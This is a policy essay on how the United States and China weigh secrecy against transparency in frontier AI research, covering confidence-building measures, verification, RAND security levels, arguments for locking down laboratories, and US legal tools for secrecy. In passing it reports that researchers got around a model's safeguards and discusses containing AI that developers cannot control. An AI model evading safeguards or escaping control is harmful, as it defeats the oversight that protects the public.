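# Secrecy and transparency in frontier AI research between rival states

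## What is kept secret, what is disclosed, and why the two aims collide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Rival states, above all the United States and China, must decide how much of that research to hide from each other. Some plans for advanced AI would protect a national lead by classifying research and restricting what laboratories publish. Others would lower the risk of a dangerous race by having rivals tell each other about their largest projects and share data and test results.

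Suppose a state's intelligence service learns that a rival has begun a training run (the computation that produces a model) far larger than any before it. The service can estimate how many chips the rival is using from the size of the site and its power supply, but it cannot tell what the model is for. The result might be a better commercial assistant, a tool for breaking into computer networks, or an AI that automates AI research and puts the rival years ahead. A cautious government will prepare for the worst of these possibilities, perhaps by starting a larger run of its own or by sabotaging the site.

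A state could reassure its rival about a training run by explaining it. But an explanation detailed enough to be convincing might also reveal how the model works, where the hardware is and how far the project has progressed, all of which a hostile state can use. This is called the transparency–security trade-off, in which information showing that a state is keeping an agreement may also help its rival against it.

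Secrecy also raises the risk that states will misread each other. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues write that misperception played a prominent part in causing both World Wars and several later conflicts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devotes the second stage of its roadmap to transparency measures, so that states do not read rapid AI progress as a sign of imminent aggression.

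### The information at stake

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training run. Even the most open scheme now under discussion would keep weights and customer data secret. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes this scheme. Roughly, anyone could read what a frontier developer's own researchers can read, including training code and architecture designs, and could run the same experiments.

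Algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run models better. It is harder to guard than weights because a new architecture can be described in a few pages or remembered by a researcher who changes jobs. Training data, which consists of text, human ratings, and large collections of practice tasks, is bulkier. It also reveals more about a model's purpose than almost anything else on the list. For example, a model whose practice tasks mostly involve network intrusion is probably intended for cyber operations.

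Information about computing capacity and plans covers the number and location of chips, the power available, and the size and date of the next training run. Plans are easy to hide, unlike buildings and power lines. Shoker and colleagues note that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring. Many proposed rules therefore impose a duty when training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold.

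Evaluation results describe what a model can do and where it fails. Developers often publish them in a system card, which also sets out the model's intended uses and limits. According to Shoker and colleagues, a card can show a model's capabilities without revealing the research details needed to rebuild it. But outsiders struggle to check a card's claims, and adversaries have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what their models can do.

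Safety methods can be hard to separate from capabilities, even though they look like the easiest thing to share. Shoker and colleagues treat safety and performance as separate streams of research, so that states could cooperate on safety while withholding performance research. For example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain bomb-building is a safety measure. But training models on human ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots far more useful. Incident reports are also difficult to share. The workshop could not settle what counts as an incident, and a report that a model had designed a biochemical agent would reveal a capability as well as warn of a danger.

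### Classification, restricted publication and commercial secrecy

Companies already keep most of this information secret for ordinary business reasons, mainly to hide their methods from other companies. They choose what to release and can change their minds at any time. This secrecy also limits outside evaluators. When METR prepared a public report on the risks of losing control of AI, the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers to its questions, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could see all the material. The evaluators could not ask for a detailed description of the training process.

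Classification is a government's formal decision that only people it has cleared may see certain information, with penalties for disclosure. A company cannot lift classification, even on its own discoveries. Restricted publication means withholding research results that are not formally classified, because of company policy, a contract, an export rule or a government request.

Events in late 2026 are a good example of restricted publication and of how it can become stricter. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses exist and that newer "post-quantum" standards do not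 share them, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The statement followed a request from the Trump administration that the laboratories pause this work, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused. The same sources say the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping service, is considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic research, and getting a first look at significant findings. These rules would come close to classification. The US government often demands clearances for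 sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science, and Reuters could not determine how it would impose the rules.

### Confidence-building measures, verification and limits

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually short of a binding limit on arms, by which states make their activities and intentions clearer to one another. The idea entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act and agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe, all voluntarily. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the practice from there into cybersecurity, outer space and biology. Catalogues sort the measures differently, but four forms recur:

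- **Communication** gives governments a direct line. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
- **Notification** means telling another state in advance, or promptly afterwards, about a defined activity or incident. For armies that was a large exercise. For AI it could be a training run above a compute threshold.
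- **Data exchange** consists of regular mutual declarations of agreed facts. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention declare research centres and vaccine plants; AI powers could declare the number and location of their large data centres.
- **Observation** lets the other side watch. A close AI equivalent is the shared evaluation, a test of a model's capabilities or safety whose method or results go to another state.

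None of this is verification, which means checking a declaration without relying on trust in whoever made it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the term for processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations, and assumes an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on evading them. A state that announces an exercise of 50,000 troops has given notification, and a neighbour that counts the troops with its own aircraft is verifying the announcement. A binding limit, by contrast, restricts the activity itself, as the 1999 Vienna Document on European security does with its rule on how many such exercises a state may hold in three years. The categories overlap somewhat, since the Stockholm Document of 1986 already provided for confidence-building measures that other states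 could verify.

The distinction matters because a government may accept one of these and refuse the next. An earlier framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), stresses that such measures are voluntary, need not restrict a country's development of AI and cannot replace treaties. They are also open to deception and selective implementation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* accordingly recommends that the two countries start by regularly exchanging information on assessing and reducing model risks, without trading concessions, and leave red lines until some trust exists.

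### Who receives the disclosure

A laboratory can disclose something to its own government, to allied governments, to a rival government or to the public, and an argument for disclosing to one is often a poor argument for disclosing to another. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes two compatible requests of developers, that they tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks and that they prevent the theft of their critical software. But even the home government may be told less than it needs to know. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) judged that voluntary information-sharing between US laboratories and federal agencies already faced hurdles and would probably prove insufficient as the drawbacks of transparency grew.

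*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would build frontier models together, while chip restrictions kept China from competing at the cutting edge. The partners would be open with each other but not with outsiders. This is a form of selective disclosure, which means revealing chosen facts to chosen parties while keeping the rest secret.

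A rival can read whatever the public can, so keeping a fact from China means keeping it from American citizens too. Two governments can, however, share data in confidence without telling their own citizens. Foreign espionage also does not explain every case of secrecy. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that the US framework for reviewing frontier models was unpublished, and that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. VandeHei likewise found no clear reason for the administration's silence about its heavier scrutiny of unreleased models.

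Most of the benefits that the METR essay claims for total research transparency come from informing outside scientists and the public, who could spot dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. The drawback it concedes, the loss of much of the American lead, comes from informing China. Publication would inform both audiences, even if the aim were to inform only the first.

### When the roadmaps meet

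The conflict becomes practical once planners set dates for their aims. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, wants frontier AI facilities to be capable of nation-state-level security by 2028 or 2029. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. A laboratory working towards that date has good reason to reduce the number of people who see its code and to control what leaves the building.

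*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite approach over the same years and relies mainly on total research transparency. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway growth in AI capability, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The scenario also includes a halt to large-scale AI research for about six months of 2029, which governments could enforce with declarations of computing capacity and physical inspections. Laboratories would therefore be admitting inspectors in the same year by which the other roadmap wants them secured against foreign states.

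The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four ways of handling the conflict between secrecy and transparency. A safety case (last column) is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build or use.

| Option | Algorithms secret at Security Level 5? | New training runs? | Informed public debate about safety cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | No | Yes | Very |
| Filtered transparency | Partly, depending on redactions | Yes | Depends on redactions |
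| Algorithmic security | Maybe | Yes | No |
| Halt to large-scale research | Not applicable | No | Not needed |

The two aims conflict directly over algorithmic insight. Both roadmaps would restrict access to model weights, and a declaration of computing capacity need not reveal any code, so a plan can combine secrecy with transparency. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents one such plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It would give the government and the public more visibility into automated AI research, develop verification technology for parties that distrust each other, and extend the American lead over China. In the full plan, IFP also calls for security guidelines to protect model weights from theft.

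The order of lock-down and data exchange still matters. A laboratory cannot take back an algorithm once a rival has read it. Lock-down is easier to reverse in principle, but the clearances, contracts and penalties it leaves behind could make a later data exchange slow or illegal. A government that adopts both milestones without deciding which takes priority will leave its laboratories preparing for incompatible duties.

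Whether secrecy or transparency should give way depends partly on two disputed questions. The first is whether secrecy preserves a lead. If rivals soon find the same ideas themselves, classification delays them only briefly. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite in their joint statement, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The second is whether disclosure reassures a rival or exposes the discloser. News of a huge training run might calm a nervous government, or it might give that government a target and a reason to hurry.

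The remaining dispute is whether anyone can check claims about AI development without revealing the research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that verification in other fields has had to avoid leaks that create serious security risks, and says the methods for large-scale AI are still at an early stage. If these methods can be made to work, states could prove much about their training runs while keeping their algorithms secret. Otherwise, a rival must either trust a state's declarations or see its research.

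## The case for keeping frontier AI research secret

The best-known argument for secrecy comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay on security, he argues that American laboratories guard their discoveries so badly that they are handing China superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, could arrive by 2027, and he expected superintelligence soon after.

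Advocates of secrecy argue that whoever leads in superintelligence may gain a decisive military advantage, and that a lead also gives its holder time to make the technology safe. In their view, the insights behind that lead take years and billions of dollars to find but very little time or money to copy, and rivals are good at stealing them. Because nobody can take back a leaked secret, they conclude that laboratories should restrict access to their research before they make their most important discoveries.

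### Why a short lead could be decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses, but a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

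The conclusion depends heavily on how much AI speeds up military progress. If AI produces more than ten years of progress per calendar year, a two-year lead amounts to over 20 years of technology, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. If AI only doubles the usual pace, the same lead amounts to about four years, which an opponent might offset with larger forces or nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow progress. He still expects armies without superintelligence to fall hopelessly behind within years, and thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI improves very quickly.

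In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, accept much of this but reject the closed national project that it seems to call for. They agree that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm every other, and argue that China would therefore not wait while the United States built it. They criticise a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot the facility and China could sabotage or attack it.

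### Expensive to find, cheap to copy

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, similarly reports that the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory four years ahead in algorithms could match a rival with 64 times its computing power.

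Aschenbrenner considers leaks a bigger problem than chip sales. He estimates that US export controls perhaps triple Chinese laboratories' computing costs, and that one year of leaked insights would cancel out that effect.

Copying an insight can be very easy. People at quantitative trading firms told Aschenbrenner that they could destroy their employer's edge by talking to a competitor for an hour, and he thinks many AI secrets are similar. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 said that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

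A stolen insight may also be more useful than a stolen model, since it applies to every later model that the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings. A rival who had learned this technique before its publication could have made each of its own models much more useful. The thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to use the insight. China has all of these, so this requirement protects better against a terrorist group than against a rival power. An insight's value also depends on how soon others find it independently, which may take weeks or years.

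### How much do rivals steal?

Aschenbrenner cites the FBI director's statement that China's hacking operation is larger than those of every other major nation combined. He also mentions the early 2024 arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. He writes that thousands of people at the laboratories could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might run a national project, powers other than China have probably penetrated the laboratories too.

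Much of this is evidence of motive and opportunity and does not establish how much China has taken. But the small number of publicly known thefts is not very reassuring either. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND report that is the source of the term "Security Level 5". The experts included government security staff and employees of frontier laboratories, and many of those in national security said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

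### A lead as time for safety

For people worried about AI itself, the most appealing part of the argument is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner expects a dangerous period in which AI systems automate AI research and improve very quickly, perhaps faster than their developers can learn to control them. The leading country might then want to "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it, by stopping for six months to check that its systems are safe, or by moving much of its computing power from capabilities to safety.

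A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. A government that thinks second place means subjugation will not accept that. Aschenbrenner sees little hope that a treaty would solve this problem. Once both governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, each has a strong incentive to break an agreement and must fear that the other will break it first.

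A lead might also give its holder bargaining power. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on other countries by offering peaceful benefits in return for restraint, as it did with nuclear technology. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead and doubted that there would be any talks on AI if China were leading (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

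A state with a lead in AI can take more precautions without falling behind, but it may choose not to. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the prospect of lasting dominance could push states to take bigger risks, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. A government that classified its research to win might be reluctant to give up some of its lead for safety. The case for secrecy would be stronger if plans for it specified in advance when the leader would slow down and for how long.

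### Why lock down early

AI laboratories need to protect their research insights before they need to protect their model weights. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to build the model. But he believed that laboratories were already discovering the techniques that would produce AGI, and that these would leak within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. If he was right, a laboratory that waited to improve security until its models were dangerous would be too late to stop China from learning how to build them.

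Work on securing model weights also needs to start early because strong protection takes years to build. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research. China could run many copies of it and catch up quickly, even from far behind. If the United States reached that point without adequate security, it would have to either press on and probably lose its model to China, or pause to build defences while its lead shrank.

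Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The German project had no published figure to check this against and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path.

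The story shows that withholding a single measurement can matter, but luck played a large part. Fermi's silence helped the Allies by leaving a German mistake uncorrected, and it would have gained them very little if Bothe had measured graphite accurately.

### Weights, insights and publication

People who favour secrecy often want different things. A laboratory could guard its weights while publishing its methods, or stop publishing while doing little to protect its offices from spies.

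Aschenbrenner wants to secure both model weights and research insights against China. He says less about restricting publication, partly because the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their main advances for commercial reasons. He complains that the laboratories keep these advances from American academics but not from Chinese spies.

Hendrycks and colleagues also list weights and research ideas as sensitive, but would protect them only from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who might leak them on principle. They consider it implausible to secure them against a superpower, because the years of extreme effort required would cripple American competitiveness and might fail anyway. They propose one firm rule on publication, an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

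The two RAND reports describe how to protect model weights and research insights, but not whether anyone should. Nevo and colleagues cover only weights. A weights file is very large, and few of the people who use a model need to copy all of it, so a laboratory can keep it on a few closely watched machines. Many more people need to know a model's architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address the harder task of protecting insights, but leave it to others to decide which insights to share.

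None of these authors proposes a general ban on publishing AI research. The Trump administration's 2026 request to pause code-breaking work and the clearances the NSA is considering for such work go further, but in a much narrower field.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues define each level by the attackers that a system should be able to withstand. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers | What the level demands |
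|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Modern platforms and basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Industry best practice with no gaps |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, and independent layers of defence |
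| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Specialised hardware and real losses of productivity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on completely isolated networks except when serving users |

An SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas an SL5 system could only plausibly claim to thwart most of its own. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. In September 2024 Haydn Belfield judged in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company met even SL3.

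The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five parallel levels of security for insights, against the same attackers. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. The lower levels resemble good corporate practice, but protection against capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions would disrupt work more than weight security does, because they apply to conversations and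 documents as well as to a file.

Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about keeping insights secret. He thinks that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of a breakthrough, and that the laboratory could vet and monitor them. This may be true while a technique is under development, but it is less plausible once engineers have to build the technique into products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that many methods must spread widely inside a company before it can use them.

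### Milestones and dates

Most of these plans give periods rather than dates. The table counts each period from the plan's publication.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Insights secure against China | Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 |
| Nevo and colleagues | Most of the urgent measures, such as fewer people with access to weights | About 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | Weights secure against states | 2027 or 2028 |
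| *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard*, summarising Aschenbrenner | A formal US government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 |
| SL5 Task Force | Frontier facilities capable of SL5 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Nevo and colleagues | Defences against the most capable states | Perhaps 2029 |

If Aschenbrenner was right about when AGI would arrive, the defences would come a year or two too late. He wanted the government to close that gap. A senior security expert told him that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Reducing the chance to below 10% would take something like a government project, with isolated data centres guarded like military bases, cleared staff working in secure rooms, and constant testing by the NSA. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), keeping weights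 from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security.

A secret AI project could not simply buy its equipment on the open market. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that existing supply chains could let China hide means of surveillance or sabotage in the data centres. Most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

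The US government has not followed this schedule. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 the laboratories had not merged and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to create the project. Export controls had also loosened. The deadline for the project itself has not yet passed.

Other proposals avoid a fixed date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, to give the United States the option of SL5 if that becomes strategically important. Belfield's plan for an allied partnership would concentrate frontier training at heavily secured sites, starting with a pilot project and growing in phases. Such an option is easier to defend than an immediate lock-down, because much of the preparation takes years and commits nobody to classifying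 research.

### The argument from misuse

Another argument for secrecy is that some results are dangerous in anyone's hands, so a government could want them kept secret even if it had no rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to a recipe for a biological weapon. Once someone publishes the recipe, any terrorist can use it indefinitely.

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but Nevo and colleagues put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Some research insights raise the same concern, because methods for improving a model after its main training are often cheap, so a small group could use them to make a public model more dangerous.

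Hendrycks and colleagues would share technology that favours defence and restrict technology that favours catastrophic attack. Supporters of openness argue that wide access also helps defenders, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this depends on which side the technology favours. Openness works well for a web browser that receives frequent security updates. A power grid or water system, however, may run for years on software with known flaws, and a cure for an engineered virus could take far longer to develop than the virus takes to spread.

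In practice, it is hard to decide what to keep secret, because defenders often need to know about a danger to fix it. Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, and banks had to make urgent repairs. Complete secrecy would have left them exposed. Lawder reported that the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks on the problem and planned to help smaller ones too.

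The misuse argument justifies less secrecy than Aschenbrenner's does. It supports hiding dangerous models and a few dangerous techniques, but not an insight that merely makes training cheaper, unless the lower cost would put dangerous models within reach of terrorists. Rivals can also cooperate on preventing misuse, since neither the American nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to have such models. At the May 2026 summit the two governments discussed a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. Cooperation may be necessary, because American secrecy cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model of similar ability.

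### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner argues that strict security serves the country even if it slows research. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to a competitor that does not, but the country does better if every company accepts it, because progress at 90% of full speed is worth more than faster progress that China copies at once. He adds that the government will eventually impose strict security anyway, and that a sudden crackdown would be more disruptive than gradual tightening.

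His reply is sound if the slowdown is small and the security works. Suppose that Chinese laboratories, without stealing anything, progress at 70% of the unrestricted American pace. If security slows American laboratories by 10%, their lead still grows by a fifth of a year's progress annually. If it slows them by 30%, the lead doesn't grow at all. Nobody has measured the actual slowdown, and RAND's experts disagreed about it most at the security levels that matter against China. According to the forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, state-proof security would slow safety research "a lot" as well as capabilities research. That would use up part of the time the lead was supposed to provide.

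Secrecy could also drive away foreign staff. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing them would send their talent abroad, possibly to the rival that the policy was meant to hold back. Aschenbrenner's point about dozens of people partly answers this, since a company could clear a small group for each secret and keep everyone else. But his measures for the final stage include extreme vetting and secure government-style facilities for all research staff, which would exclude many people. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer better background checks and a lower security target, and accept that China will steal some things.

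The remaining objection is that secrecy hides mistakes from outside reviewers. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that laboratories already keep their strongest models to themselves for months. In August 2025, OpenAI had an unreleased model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney say such models need protection from theft, but warn that policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers they may pose. They want both stronger security and more oversight.

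Supporters of secrecy can reply that a government could give some reviewers security clearances. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that properly testing a model's safeguards requires government involvement anyway, because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Aschenbrenner also regards security as a safety measure, because an isolated data centre helps contain an AI that its developers cannot control.

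Cleared reviewers would catch some errors, but a secretive project would have fewer reviewers and would choose them itself. Compartmentalisation would also prevent many of the project's own researchers from checking one another's work. Bothe's mistake about graphite survived because secrecy separated him from the people who could have corrected it. An American project that divided its staff in the same way could make a similar mistake about whether its AI was safe.

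## How a government can make AI research secret

The US government's legal powers to keep the laboratories' discoveries secret are patchy, although the case for secrecy assumes that it could do so. Congress and past presidents designed most of these powers for weapons or for government-funded research, but private companies fund nearly all frontier AI research in the United States.

| Tool | What it can keep secret | Does it reach privately funded research? |
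|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Only when a company works for the government or gives it control |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Yes, but only nuclear data |
| Patent secrecy order | An invention described in a US patent application | Yes, once the inventor applies |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology and software | Yes, but they only restrict sharing with foreigners |
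| Contract terms | Whatever the contract covers | Yes, if the company signs |
| Informal request | Whatever the company agrees to withhold | Yes, if the company complies |

### Classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the conditions for classifying information. An official must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The information must also belong to the government, come from work by or for the government, or be under the government's control. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

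Suppose Anthropic funds its own research and discovers a better training method. An official cannot classify the method just because they consider it dangerous. The company also keeps control of its own copy if it describes the method to the government. But officials can classify their own analysis of the method and later work that the company does for them under contract.

Classified information is also awkward to protect in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, notes that a trial over a leak can confirm the secret or expose more of it. Officials therefore often discipline leakers internally.

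### Nuclear data

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of the material inside them. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because they are secret from the moment someone creates them. No official has to classify them first, and it doesn't matter who paid for the work. The Act would bind a physicist who worked out a warhead design at home, and presumably also a company whose AI model produced one.

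No equivalent law covers AI research. Mark and Scher consider the Act a reasonable precedent for one, but they think Congress would have to pass it, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such large powers without clear authorisation.

The law would also be hard to write. Nuclear secrecy applies to a particular weapon and a few materials, while a method for training a better hacking tool may also train a better translation program. Congress could limit the law to training runs above a compute threshold, but that would miss important algorithmic insights from small experiments. If it limited the law to dangerous capabilities instead, researchers would often not know whether a discovery was secret until they had tested it.

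### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

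These orders can bind inventors who have never taken government money. But they apply only when someone seeks a patent, and a patent normally requires a public explanation of the invention. A laboratory that wants to hide a training method has little reason to apply and can keep the method as a trade secret instead. The Act therefore does little to control the insights that laboratories guard most closely.

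### Export controls

Export controls are the strongest tool that already applies to private AI companies. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed technology or software abroad, regardless of who funded it. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer on its staff read certain code.

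Export controls generally exempt published technology and fundamental research intended for publication. They can stop a company from explaining a method privately to a foreigner, but usually can't stop it from publishing the method, so they work better for model weights and trade secrets than for academic work. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

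In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls far more aggressively. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality.

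The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* inferred that it was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but none had been this broad.

Reuters later obtained the letter. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The two accounts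 are compatible, since a model without working safeguards would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. His letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026), mentioned deemed exports. The order concerned finished models, but a similar order covering unpublished training methods could stop the laboratories' many foreign researchers from doing their jobs.

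### Contracts and informal requests

The government can also write secrecy into contracts. Defense Department contracts often forbid contractors to release even unclassified information about their work without approval. People who receive security clearances sign nondisclosure agreements, which courts enforce strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

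A contract does not normally cover research that a company does separately with its own money. But a company that sells models to the government may accept wider restrictions to keep its customer.

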